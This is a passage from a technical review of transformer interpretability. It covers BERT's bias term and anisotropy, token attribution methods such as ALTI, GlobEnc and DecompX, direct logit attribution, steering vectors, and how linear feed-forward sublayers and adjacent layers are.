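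- The feed-forward term scores 0.4 or more in most layers.
- The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and accounts for up to 23% of the output.

Since the scores sum to 1, the feed-forward term must be above 0.42 at the output. Mickus, Paperno and Constant suspect that part of its lead comes from its position. The feed-forward sublayer comes after attention in each layer, so its output goes through one fewer normalization.

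They then tested which terms BERT needs to fill in missing words, the task it was trained on. Following BERT's training procedure, they selected 15% of the tokens, masked most of them, replaced some with random tokens and left the rest unchanged. They predicted the original tokens from the full vector or from some of its terms, once with BERT's own output projection and again with new projections trained separately for each combination of terms.

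| Terms used | BERT's own projection | Newly trained projection |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57.33% | 55.69% |
| All but the biases | 32.45% | 55.49% |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.78% | 53.69% |
| Feed-forward only | 1.36% | 53.77% |
| Attention only | 39.64% | 49.28% |
| Biases only | 4.44% | 9.72% |

Leaving out the bias term lowers the performance of BERT's own projection by almost 25 percentage points but makes practically no difference to a newly trained one. One would expect this if the bias term were close to a constant. Removing a constant vector changes the score of each vocabulary entry by a fixed amount, which a newly trained projection can learn to offset but BERT's own can't.

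The bias term can't be entirely constant, because it predicted 9.72% of the targets correctly. A constant would give the same prediction every time, and always guessing "the" would be right for only 6%. The bias term varies from token to token through the factors $1/\sigma$ and the subtracted means, but this variation has little to do with meaning. When Mickus, Paperno and Constant trained classifiers to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, the attention term reached 66.7% accuracy and the feed-forward term 64.6%. The bias term reached 57.3%, barely above the 57% from always choosing the most frequent sense.

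### The bias term as a source of anisotropy

Mickus, Paperno and Constant conclude from these measurements that the bias term pushes every embedding toward one region of the space, which "likely induces part of the anisotropy" that others had found. The term is a combination of at most 50 fixed vectors, two for each of BERT's 25 normalizations, and only the weights in the combination depend on the token. Up to 23% of the output therefore lies in a subspace of at most 50 dimensions, out of 768.

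The signs of the weights are better evidence for this than the count of dimensions, since vectors could be spread evenly around zero within those 50 dimensions. Each learned bias enters $\mathbf c$ multiplied by a product of $1/\sigma$ factors, which is always positive, so the bias shifts every token in the same direction. Only the part from subtracting means can change sign between tokens. Unless the biases cancel out, their sum has a mean well away from zero and so contributes to the common offset.

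How large an effect to expect is harder to say. Suppose that $\mathbf c$ always points in the same direction, and that its average cosine with the output vectors is $\kappa$. The average of the output vectors, each scaled to length 1, then has a component of $\kappa$ in that direction. The mean cosine equals the squared length of this average, so

$$\text{mean cosine} \ge \kappa^2 .$$

A score of 0.23 doesn't determine $\kappa$, because the score also depends on the length of $\mathbf c$. If $\mathbf c$ is half as long as the output vector, $\kappa$ is about 0.46 and the mean cosine must be at least 0.21. If the two are equally long, $\kappa$ is 0.23 and the mean cosine must be at least 0.05. The common direction could therefore be strong or weak. Mickus, Paperno and Constant did not measure anisotropy with and without the term.

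The other terms also have means, which could point in the opposite direction to the bias term. The masked-word results suggest this may happen. With BERT's own projection, the feed-forward term alone did worse than always guessing "the", and adding it to the attention term lowered accuracy from 39.64% to 22.20%. Adding the biases then raised accuracy to 57.17%. One possible explanation is that the feed-forward term contains an offset that the biases partly cancel. If so, removing the bias term might reduce anisotropy less than expected, or even increase it.

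The bias term has the highest score of the four terms at layer 11, the same layer of BERT where Timkey and van Schijndel found a rogue dimension, so the two findings may be related. They have the same cause if the biases are concentrated in that dimension, but neither paper checks this.

Fine-tuning complicates the link to the conjecture. Mickus, Paperno and Constant also examined two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one trained to label names in text and one to answer questions by selecting a passage. The bias term had a much smaller share in both than in the original. Both tasks involve classification, which Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh expect to make outputs more anisotropic. If it does so here, the added anisotropy would have to come from something other than the biases, such as clusters that form around the labels.

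Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, more directly studied one bias, the shift $\beta$ in the last normalization before the output matrix. It moves predictions toward common words. Without it, GPT-2 small predicted rare words far too often, though the effect was slight in the largest GPT-2. In BERT base, the vectors just before this shift were nearly perpendicular to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. The shift therefore gives them a shared component that they did not have one step earlier. An offset at the output can thus come from a single addition at the end, without any counterpart in the layers below.

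The same bias is also connected to the bottom of the network through BERT's tied embeddings, rather than through the residual stream. The output word vectors are also the word vectors that enter the first layer. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the bias's direction from these vectors, their mean cosine fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Part of the anisotropy at the bottom therefore lies along the direction of a bias at the top, and the shared matrix is enough to explain why.

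Numbers from one BERT model also may not apply to others. Mickus and Vázquez extended the decomposition to translation models, which need a fifth term for attention to the source sentence. They trained three Russian-to-English models on the same data from different random starting points. For each model, they measured the correlation between changes in translation quality during training and changes in the cosine between the bias term and the total. The strength of the correlation ranged from about 0.10 in one model to 0.41 in another. They conclude that models trained under similar conditions need not develop similar vector spaces.

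For many current models, the bias term can't be the explanation. Ferrando and colleagues list Llama, PaLM and OLMo among those that leave out biases. Llama 2 also uses normalization without mean subtraction, which has no shift either, so its $\mathbf c$ is zero. Diera and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, still has a high mean cosine in every layer. Averaging over tokens distributes over the sum, so the common offset of any layer is exactly the mean input term plus the mean attention, feed-forward and bias terms. In CodeLlama the bias term is zero, so the whole offset has to come from the embeddings, the attention heads and the feed-forward sublayers.

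## Attribution methods built on the sum

An attribution method scores how much each component or input token contributed to a hidden state or a prediction. Most of the papers that Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh cite for additivity concern such methods. Dividing a hidden state among components requires only the residual sum. Dividing it among input tokens is harder, because every hidden state after the first layer is a mixture of tokens that then passes through nonlinear steps. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers extended token attribution to more of the transformer, one part at a time.

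### From attention weights to vector norms

Researchers at first treated attention weights as contributions. If a head gave token $j$ a weight of 0.9, they took token $j$ to account for 90% of the head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that each weight multiplies a vector, whose length matters as well. A head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$. They therefore score token $j$ by

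$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| .$$

A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.5 gives a weighted vector of length 0.45, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10 gives one of length 1. BERT's heads put large weights on special tokens, such as the separator between two sentences, but the vectors of these tokens are short, so they contribute little when measured by the length of the weighted vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which compares several of these methods, also reports that vector lengths and weights correlate negatively for frequent tokens.

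This score covers only what the heads produce. The residual connection then adds $x_i$ itself, and BERT normalizes the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included both steps. With the standard deviation held fixed, normalization distributes over the sum. If $g$ stands for its linear part, the output for token $i$ is exactly

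$$\tilde x_i = \sum_j g\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j)\Big) + g(x_i) + \beta ,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The terms from other tokens mix context into the hidden state. The terms from token $i$ itself, through attention or the residual connection, preserve what was there. To compare the two, they define a mixing ratio, which is the norm of the context part divided by the sum of the norms of both parts.

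In BERT base, the average mixing ratio is 97.1% when measured by attention weights and 85.2% when measured by the norms of the weighted vectors. Including the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and also including normalization lowers it to 18.8%. RoBERTa base gives similar results, ending at 16.2%. The residual connection lowers the ratio because it carries much longer vectors than attention adds to them. Smaller models mix more, with a ratio of 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the large one.

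A low ratio favours the conjecture in one respect, since a sublayer that adds little passes on most of its input's anisotropy. But *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual connection dominates the ratio and carries a vector that earlier layers have already mixed. Small changes also add up, so if each of BERT's 12 layers kept 81.2% of a hidden state and replaced the rest, only about 8% of the original would remain after the last layer. In the four-term decomposition, the embedding likewise made up a very small share of BERT's output.

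### From one layer to the whole network

The 2021 method assigns contributions to the hidden states that enter a layer, which are not yet the words of the text. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, connects the layers by matrix multiplication. Let $C^l$ be a table for layer $l$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of token $j$ in the output for token $i$, so that each row sums to one. The shares of the original input tokens after $l$ layers are then

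$$R^l = C^l\, C^{l-1} \cdots C^1 .$$

Suppose a text has two tokens, and at each layer each token's representation takes 80% from itself and 20% from the other. After two layers, the token's own share is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Abnar and Zuidema built $C$ from attention weights and gave the residual connection a fixed share of one half, which is inconsistent with the measured mixing ratios.

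GlobEnc, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the multiplication but uses the norms from the 2021 method as the table entries. It also accounts for the normalization after the feed-forward sublayer, but not for the feed-forward computation itself.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to the norm. A long vector may point away from the total, and a squared norm gives great weight to rogue dimensions. Their method, ALTI, measures distance instead. Write $T_i(x_j)$ for everything in the attention sublayer's output $y_i$ that comes from token $j$, after residual connection and normalization. The share of token $j$ is

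$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. A vector close to the output gets a large share, and one that lies further from the output than the origin does gets none. In the two-dimensional example from the four-term decomposition, the attention vector $(0.8, -1.6)$ was the longest part of the total $(2, 1)$ but perpendicular to it. Its distance from the total is $1.2 + 2.6 = 3.8$, more than the total's own length of 3, so ALTI's formula would give it zero where a norm would rank it first. ALTI then combines the layers by rollout, and it leaves out the feed-forward sublayer. A follow-up from the same group extended it to translation models, where a prediction depends on both the source sentence and the words translated so far.

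To support using direction, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà plotted mean cosines layer by layer on 500 samples of SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. The outputs $y_i$ were strongly anisotropic. The vectors $T_i(x_j)$ that add up to them were less so, and in the first layers they were almost isotropic. So a sum can be anisotropic without anisotropic summands, at least when each summand is the contribution of a single token.

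There are several possible reasons, and the plot doesn't distinguish between them. The bias terms belong to $y_i$ but to none of the $T_i(x_j)$, so an offset from them would appear only in the total. The average also weights every $T_i(x_j)$ equally, although the one that contains the residual connection is usually far longer than the others and largely determines the total's direction. Finally, a weak common direction grows stronger when vectors are added or averaged. If independent vectors of similar length have a mean cosine of 0.05, which most people would call isotropic, sums of 25 such vectors have a mean cosine of 0.57. Real token contributions are neither independent nor equally long, but the same tendency should hold.

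### Tests of faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Researchers have no correct answers to check against, so they usually delete tokens and see how the prediction changes. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà use two standard scores. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the top-ranked 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the average drop when only those tokens remain, and it should be low.

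*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses another test, on sentences whose grammar depends on one cue word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the model has to choose "do" over "does" to agree with "pictures". The test blanks out one input token at a time, records how far the probability of the right word falls, and correlates these drops with the attribution scores. The same paper proposes its own method, Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vectors to zero within a layer and measures how much the layer's outputs change. Value Zeroing recomputes the layer instead of dividing a sum, so it includes the feed-forward sublayer without linearizing anything.

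| Token scores for BERT, combined by rollout | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Correlation with blank-out drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.074 | 0.270 | −0.10 |
| Norms, attention only (2020) | – | – | 0.19 |
| Norms with residual and normalization (2021) | 0.134 | 0.180 | −0.08 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | – | – | 0.26 |

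The first two columns come from a BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment on SST-2, and the last from pre-trained BERT on the agreement sentences. ALTI also beat integrated gradients, a popular method based on the model's derivatives, which scored 0.223 and 0.084 on the sentiment task. Most of ALTI's advantage over the 2021 norms comes from using distances. Switching from norms to distances, while still squaring coordinates, raised comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.300. Then replacing the squares with absolute values added only 0.017.

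Adding the residual connection and normalization made the decomposition more complete, but the correlation in the last column fell from 0.19 to −0.08. Even the best method reaches only 0.26. An exact sum can therefore be a poor guide to what the model used. The methods are also hard to rank on this evidence, because ALTI and Value Zeroing each came first in the test run by their own developers. As Ferrando and colleagues mention in their survey of interpretability methods, removing words from a sentence makes it unlike anything the model normally sees, so part of the resulting drop in these tests may come from the oddness of the input.

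### Through the feed-forward sublayer

The feed-forward sublayer contains about two-thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT, according to *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023). The hidden state it receives already contains contributions from many tokens, and the sublayer can strengthen some and weaken others. The norm-based methods left the sublayer out because its activation function does not distribute over a sum.

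BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth version of the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose token A contributes 1 to the input of a neuron and token B contributes −2. The neuron receives −1 and returns $\mathrm{GELU}(-1) = -0.159$. Applying GELU to each contribution separately gives 0.841 and −0.046, which sum to 0.796. There is no unique way to divide −0.159 between the two tokens.

The usual remedy is to replace the activation function $g$, at the input $s$ that the neuron actually received, with a straight line. A straight line does distribute over a sum. If the tokens' contributions are $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and add up to $s$, the tangent line gives

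$$g(s) = g'(s)\sum_k t_k + \big[g(s) - s\,g'(s)\big],$$

with a remainder in brackets that belongs to no token. One can also draw the line from the origin to the point $(s, g(s))$, which leaves no remainder:

$$g(s) = \frac{g(s)}{s}\sum_k t_k .$$

Both equations are exact, but they can disagree even about the sign of a contribution.

| Line | Token A | Token B | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
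| Tangent | −0.083 | 0.167 | −0.242 | −0.159 |
| Through the origin | 0.159 | −0.317 | 0 | −0.159 |

Kobayashi and colleagues derive the line through the origin from integrated gradients. They move the neuron's input along a straight path from zero to its actual value and average the slope of the activation over that path. Since the activation depends only on the sum of the contributions, the average slope is the same for every token and equals $g(s)/s$. They applied this to eleven BERT-type masked language models and two small next-word models, GPT-2 and OPT. To measure how much a component changes the pattern of contributions between tokens, they ranked the contributions before and after it and subtracted the rank correlation from 1. The average change from the feed-forward computation was 0.21 in BERT base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while the average change from normalization was 0.27 in BERT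 base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The residual connection and normalization around the feed-forward computation tended to cancel part of its effect.

*DecompX* (2023), the successor to GlobEnc from the same group, also linearizes the feed-forward sublayer and drops rollout. Rollout reduces each contribution to a single positive number at every layer, so two opposing contributions both count in full even if a later layer cancels them. *DecompX* keeps one vector per token through every layer, then passes it through the classifier to get a score for each label. ALTI can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, because it stops before the classifier. *DecompX* reports more faithful results than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods on several datasets.

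Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use tangent lines. At every layer $l$ they write the hidden state of token $i$ as

$$x_{l,i} = \sum_{k \le i} x_{l,i,k} + b_{l,i},$$

with one vector for each input token $k$ and one term that collects the biases. At the bottom, token $i$'s own vector is its embedding and all the other terms are zero. Each layer then sends every term through the same steps: normalization with the standard deviation of the full hidden state, attention with the weights from the actual run, and the feed-forward sublayer with the slopes from the actual run. The remainders from the tangent lines go into $b_{l,i}$.

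A token's score is the difference in the next word's log probability before and after subtracting the token's final contribution from the model's output scores. Computing it takes only one run of the model. This subtraction differs from removing the token from the text because the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes keep the values they had with the token present.

Oh and Schuler calculated these scores for OPT with 125 million parameters, mostly to find out what kinds of words matter for predictions. They took the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words. How often the two words occur together explained its score best, followed by whether they were grammatically related, while whether they referred to the same thing added little. Ranking earlier words in the sentence by score identified grammatical partners 56% of the time, compared with 29% for random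 choice. It identified the antecedents of personal pronouns only 27% of the time, compared with 37% for always picking the most recent word of the same type. The scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms. Oh and Schuler did not run a deletion test, so the faithfulness of the scores is an open question.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, build their decomposition on the ReLU activation, $\max(0, s)$. ReLU multiplies a neuron's input by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, so the tangent passes through the origin and the two choices of line are the same. For a given text, which neurons are on is fixed, and the sublayer is linear apart from its biases. Yang and colleagues tested their decomposition on sentiment classification and machine translation and found it competitive with other methods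 in efficiency and fidelity. OPT also uses ReLU, so Oh and Schuler's results would have been the same with the other line.

For models with smoother activations, the choice of line affects conclusions about anisotropy. In the GELU example, the tangent assigns −0.242 to the bias term, which is larger in magnitude than the neuron's entire output, while the line through the origin assigns it nothing. Two researchers could therefore both decompose the same layer's common offset exactly and still disagree about how much of it comes from the biases and how much from the words.

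### Direct logit attribution

Dividing by component avoids this problem, because each feed-forward sublayer gets credit for its whole output, however it computed it. Direct logit attribution uses this to explain a single prediction. Since the final hidden state is a sum, so is the score, or logit, of each vocabulary entry $w$. Component $c$ with output $f^c$ contributes

$$A_c(w) = f^c \cdot W_U[w],$$

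where $W_U[w]$ is the output vector of $w$. The final normalization has to go in first, with its divisor held at the value from the actual run. The formula also works for single heads and single neurons, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used it to study why language models so often produce a word they have been told to avoid. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana wrote 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and added an instruction not to use that word. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the word. The figures below are average contributions to the forbidden word's logit at layer 27, for prompts where the model gave the word a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction.

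| Outcome | Prompts | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 438 | +12.4 | −0.8 |
| Success | 465 | +9.7 | −1.2 |

In both failures and successes, the feed-forward sublayer pushes toward the forbidden word and attention pushes slightly against it. The groups differ by about 2.8 logits in the feed-forward contribution and 0.4 in the attention contribution. Without the instruction, the two groups' contributions were nearly identical. Some difference is unavoidable, since the forbidden word by definition scores high in a failure, but the method locates most of the difference in the feed-forward sublayer. Attention weights would not have revealed this, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

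The absolute size of these numbers can be misleading, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the output vectors share a common offset, a component that writes in that direction raises every word's logit. Direct logit attribution then gives the component a large score, even though this shared increase has no effect on the prediction. Anisotropy in the output matrix can therefore inflate the scores. Comparing two words removes the common part, because $f^c \cdot (W_U[w] - W_U[o])$ depends only on how their output vectors differ. Rana reports only the forbidden word's logit, so part of the +12.4 may be shared with other words.

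The method also covers only a component's direct effect. A vector that an early layer adds can influence the prediction mainly by changing what later layers compute, and direct logit attribution attributes that influence to the later layers. Activation patching captures both direct and indirect effects by replacing an activation with the one from a different run and letting the rest of the network respond. Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from the run without the instruction. The probability of the forbidden word rose by 0.38 in successes when the replacement was at layer 27, and fell by 0.15 in failures when it was at layer 24. Replacing a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. So the late residual stream carries the effect of the instruction, but no single attention sublayer at that position does.

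### Sending the target backward

Patching every component separately takes a run of the model for each one. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, estimate direct and indirect effects together with one forward and one backward pass. They start from the output vector of the predicted word, which they call the target, and carry it down through the network. At each sublayer they add the directions in its input that would have raised the target's score by way of that sublayer. If $t^{(0)}$ is the vector that arrives at the bottom, an input token with embedding $x^{(0)}$ gets the score

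$$S = x^{(0)} \cdot t^{(0)} .$$

A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target vector at its level. Using only the final target vector would give direct logit attribution, so the terms added to the target vector at lower levels represent the indirect effects.

Most current models use a feed-forward sublayer called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a value. Credit for the product could go to either factor, and Jantsch and colleagues split it equally. They linearize the gate's activation function by using the ratio of its output to its input. For attention, the older decompositions hold the weights constant and credit only the vectors that the weights multiply. Layer-wise Target Propagation assigns half the credit to those vectors and half to the calculation of the weights. This is closer to how the model works, but the softmax in that calculation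 has no exact linear form, so the scores no longer add up to the logit. On 200 prompts that ask for a fact, the normalized gap between the scores' sum and the logit averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for a common alternative, multiplying each input by its gradient.

Jantsch and colleagues tested faithfulness by setting token embeddings to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their total score is the probability that remains when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, minus the probability that remains when those tokens are removed, combined over different numbers of tokens. Their method scored 28.1 on factual prompts, 74.8 on reading comprehension and 30.2 on film reviews. The runners-up scored 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9, and all three used plain attention weights, either from the last layer or averaged over layers. The norm-based methods were supposed to improve on this practice.

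The results for ranking components are less clear-cut. On the factual prompts, the new method scored 123.5, and ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.8. On a task where the model has to pick the right name to end a sentence, the simple ranking scored higher, 92.9 to 86.9. The new method's scores on that task correlated at 0.80 with those from exact patching of all 1,024 attention heads on 200 examples, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.

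The method took 129 seconds on the reading-comprehension texts, while activation patching and DePass each took about 5,400. DePass is a 2025 method that sends each component's vector forward through the frozen network.

The equal split of credit is a compromise. Jantsch and colleagues varied the split and found that rankings of input tokens were best with 50 to 70% of the credit on the vectors being moved. Rankings of components were best with about 20% on those vectors and the rest on the gates and attention weights. If there were one correct way to divide credit in the nonlinear steps, it would probably work best for both kinds of ranking.

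None of these methods measures how much each component contributes to a layer's anisotropy. ALTI comes nearest with its plot of mean cosines, but it uses the plot only to justify a distance measure. The component sum would allow such a measurement. In a pre-norm model, a layer's common offset $m$ is the sum of the average outputs $m_c$ of the components below it, the embedding included, so

$$|m|^2 = \sum_c m \cdot m_c .$$

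Each term measures how much one component lengthens or shortens the offset, and computing it doesn't require choosing a line. Comparing the terms at successive layers would show whether the offset near the bottom of the network comes from the same directions as the offset at the top.

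## Why additive does not mean linear or independent

The component sum shows how much each component adds to a layer's common offset, but it can't predict how the offset would change if one component's output were different. Every sublayer above that component would receive a new input and compute a new output. Descriptions of transformers as additive often run together three separate properties:

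- **Additivity:** a hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the sublayer outputs below it. This is true by construction in a pre-norm model, and true of a post-norm model once the normalization factors are held fixed.
- **Linearity:** a later hidden state is a linear function of an earlier one. This is false in general.
- **Independence:** a component's output does not depend on what other components have added. Only measurements on trained models can show how nearly this holds.

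Suppose a residual stream is a single number $h$, and two sublayers add their outputs to it in turn. The lower one computes $\max(0, h)$ and the upper one $-\max(0, h-1)$. If the stream starts at 1, it ends at $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If it starts at 2, it ends at $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$. If it starts at −1, both sublayers output zero and it ends at −1. Each result is exactly the sum of the starting value and the two outputs. But raising the starting value from 1 to 2 doesn't change the result, while lowering it from 1 to −1 lowers the result by 2, so the result is not linear in the starting value. The sublayers are not independent either, because the upper one subtracts more when the lower one adds more.

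### Linear with respect to what?

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* to using the architecture as an argument for tools such as the logit lens. The hidden state $h_l$ can be written as

$$h_l = \mathcal{H}\,\mathbf 1 ,$$

where the columns of the matrix $\mathcal H$ are the sublayer outputs and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is linear in the sublayer outputs. It would be more useful if it predicted the effect of an edit, such as adding a steering vector $v$ to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour. One might hope that the later state becomes $\mathcal H\mathbf 1 + v$, or at least $\mathcal H\mathbf 1$ plus some simple function of $v$. Neither is true, because every column above the edit changes too.

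*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives equations for what happens instead. If $F_k$ is the update that layer $k$ computes, and the edit adds $\alpha v$ just before layer $q$, the final state is

$$h_L(\alpha) = h_q + \alpha v + \sum_{k=q}^{L-1} F_k\big(h_k(\alpha)\big).$$

The edit remains a separate term in the sum, but every term also depends on $\alpha$ through activation functions, normalization and attention, none of which is linear.

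Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense. Its state is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest output and zero on the others. If this counts as linearity, every neural network is linear, so linearity can't explain why a method works on transformers in particular.

The comparison seems right about linearity, but the residual sum can still be useful. With only one non-zero weight, the decomposition has a single term and gives no information about earlier layers, whereas a residual network has a separate term for every component.

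### Why additive edits often work anyway

Additive edits do work in some cases. Hewitt suggests that this may be because training has found functions that use the additive flow of information, which residual connections probably make easier to learn. On this view, whether an additive edit works depends on what the model has learned, so each method has to be judged by its results.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that a small change $\delta$ in the input of a residual sublayer becomes approximately $\delta + J\delta$ in the result, where $J$ is the matrix of the sublayer's derivatives. Without the residual connection, only $J\delta$ would remain. The architecture therefore preserves a small edit unless the sublayer happens to cancel it. This persistence does not imply linearity, because $J$ differs from one text to the next.

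In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It, using one vector at one layer in each run. They measured how each token's hidden states shifted at later layers. In Qwen, individual tokens' shifts had a cosine of at least 0.8 with the average shift at the next layer, and the cosine stayed above 0.3 at all later layers. But the shifts soon became nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained at those later layers. Steering vectors at any layer but the last produced similar average shifts at the top layer, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them.

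Adding the same vector to every token adds to the common offset, so these results also show what can happen to an offset as it passes through higher layers. The part that remains common to all tokens can become small. If the shifts have similar lengths, a cosine of 0.3 with the average shift implies a mean cosine of only about 0.09 between two tokens' shifts.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the amount of an injected vector remaining along its original direction decays exponentially over later layers. Growth of the residual stream can't explain the decay, because the amount is measured as an absolute length, not a share of the total. In a pre-norm model the injected vector stays in the sum, so later sublayers must be adding vectors that point partly in the opposite direction.

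### Linear maps fitted to feed-forward sublayers

With its attention weights fixed, an attention sublayer is a linear map plus a constant. The feed-forward sublayer is nonlinear, but it might be close to linear in practice, since GELU is almost a straight line for large positive inputs. Mickus, Paperno and Constant tested this in BERT by fitting the best linear map from each feed-forward sublayer's standardized inputs to its standardized outputs, using the same 900,000 tokens as for their importance scores. Depending on the layer, these maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained. If they had fit perfectly, BERT's output would have been little more than a weighted sum of word vectors.

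Other models vary more. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, calculated exact least-squares fits for all 36 feed-forward sublayers of three small models and scored them on held-out text. Whipp also tested two sublayers of a larger model, TinyLlama, to check the effect of scale.

| Model | Variance explained, least linear sublayer | Variance explained, most linear sublayer |
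|---|---|---|
| BERT base | about 0.40 | about 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.996 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| llama-160m | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B (two sublayers) | 0.04 | 0.07 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, yet a linear map explains 95% of the variance in GPT-2's second feed-forward sublayer and only 45% in Pythia's. A sublayer's linearity therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

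A high score can come from a single direction with very large variance. GPT-2's third sublayer scores 0.996 overall because one such direction dominates the score, much as rogue dimensions dominate cosines. The median score of its individual output coordinates is only 0.16. Pythia's first sublayer scores 0.92 overall and 0.89 for the median coordinate, so it is linear in most of its coordinates. Scores can also be too low if the fit is poor. After 3,000 training steps, a linear map for GPT-2's second sublayer scored only 0.25, although the exact solution scores 0.95.

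Even a small share of variance that a linear map leaves unexplained can matter a lot. When Whipp replaced llama-160m's first feed-forward sublayer with a linear map that explained 96% of its variance, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from about 41 to about 117. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, made the same kind of replacement in larger models, one sublayer at a time. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% at layer 10 to 513% at layer 0.

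### Near-linearity from one layer to the next

The title of *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) seems to contradict all this. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues centred the hidden states of two adjacent layers and fitted the best linear map from one to the other. The map explained about 99% of the variance in decoder models such as GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM.

This score includes the residual connection, which copies the lower state into the upper one. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtract the lower state and try to predict only what the layer added, linearity "significantly decreases". They attribute the high score partly to how little each layer adds.

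A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred hidden states before and after a layer, and let $C = Y - X$ be the layer's centred contributions. Any linear map that predicts $C$ from $X$ becomes a map that predicts $Y$ when we add the identity to it, and the errors are the same. If $R^2_C$ is the share of variance that the best map explains in $C$, then

$$1 - \text{score} = (1 - R^2_C)\,\frac{\|C\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

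Suppose a layer's contributions are a tenth as large as the stream, so that the last factor is 0.01. The score is then at least 0.99 even if the contributions are pure noise. If a linear map explains half of their variance, the score is 0.995. So a score of 0.99 shows that adjacent hidden states are similar, but it gives almost no information about what the layer computes.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports the explained share for the contributions alone. In Mistral 7B, it rises from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2, it is about 0.95 at every depth, which is surprising given how nonlinear some of GPT-2's feed-forward sublayers are. Part of the difference may come from the method. Salfati fitted whole layers, including attention, and scored them on the same 8,192 tokens used for the fit. The score also doesn't subtract the mean, so any constant vector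 that a layer adds to all tokens counts as explained.

Even a good fit holds only for the inputs a layer normally receives. Replacing Mistral's last layer with a linear map raised perplexity by just 1.71. But when Salfati replaced five layers one after another, the explained share fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement changed the inputs of the layers above, as expected from Hewitt's argument.

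Training can also change how linear the contributions are. Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, and linearity rose in every case, by 0.004 to 0.382. The models remained additive throughout.

### Layers that correct each other

Mickus, Paperno and Constant state that their four terms are not independent, since the normalization factors depend on earlier hidden states. They do see a hint of partial independence in other researchers' finding that transformers tolerate some reordering of their layers. More direct tests have since found components that respond to each other.

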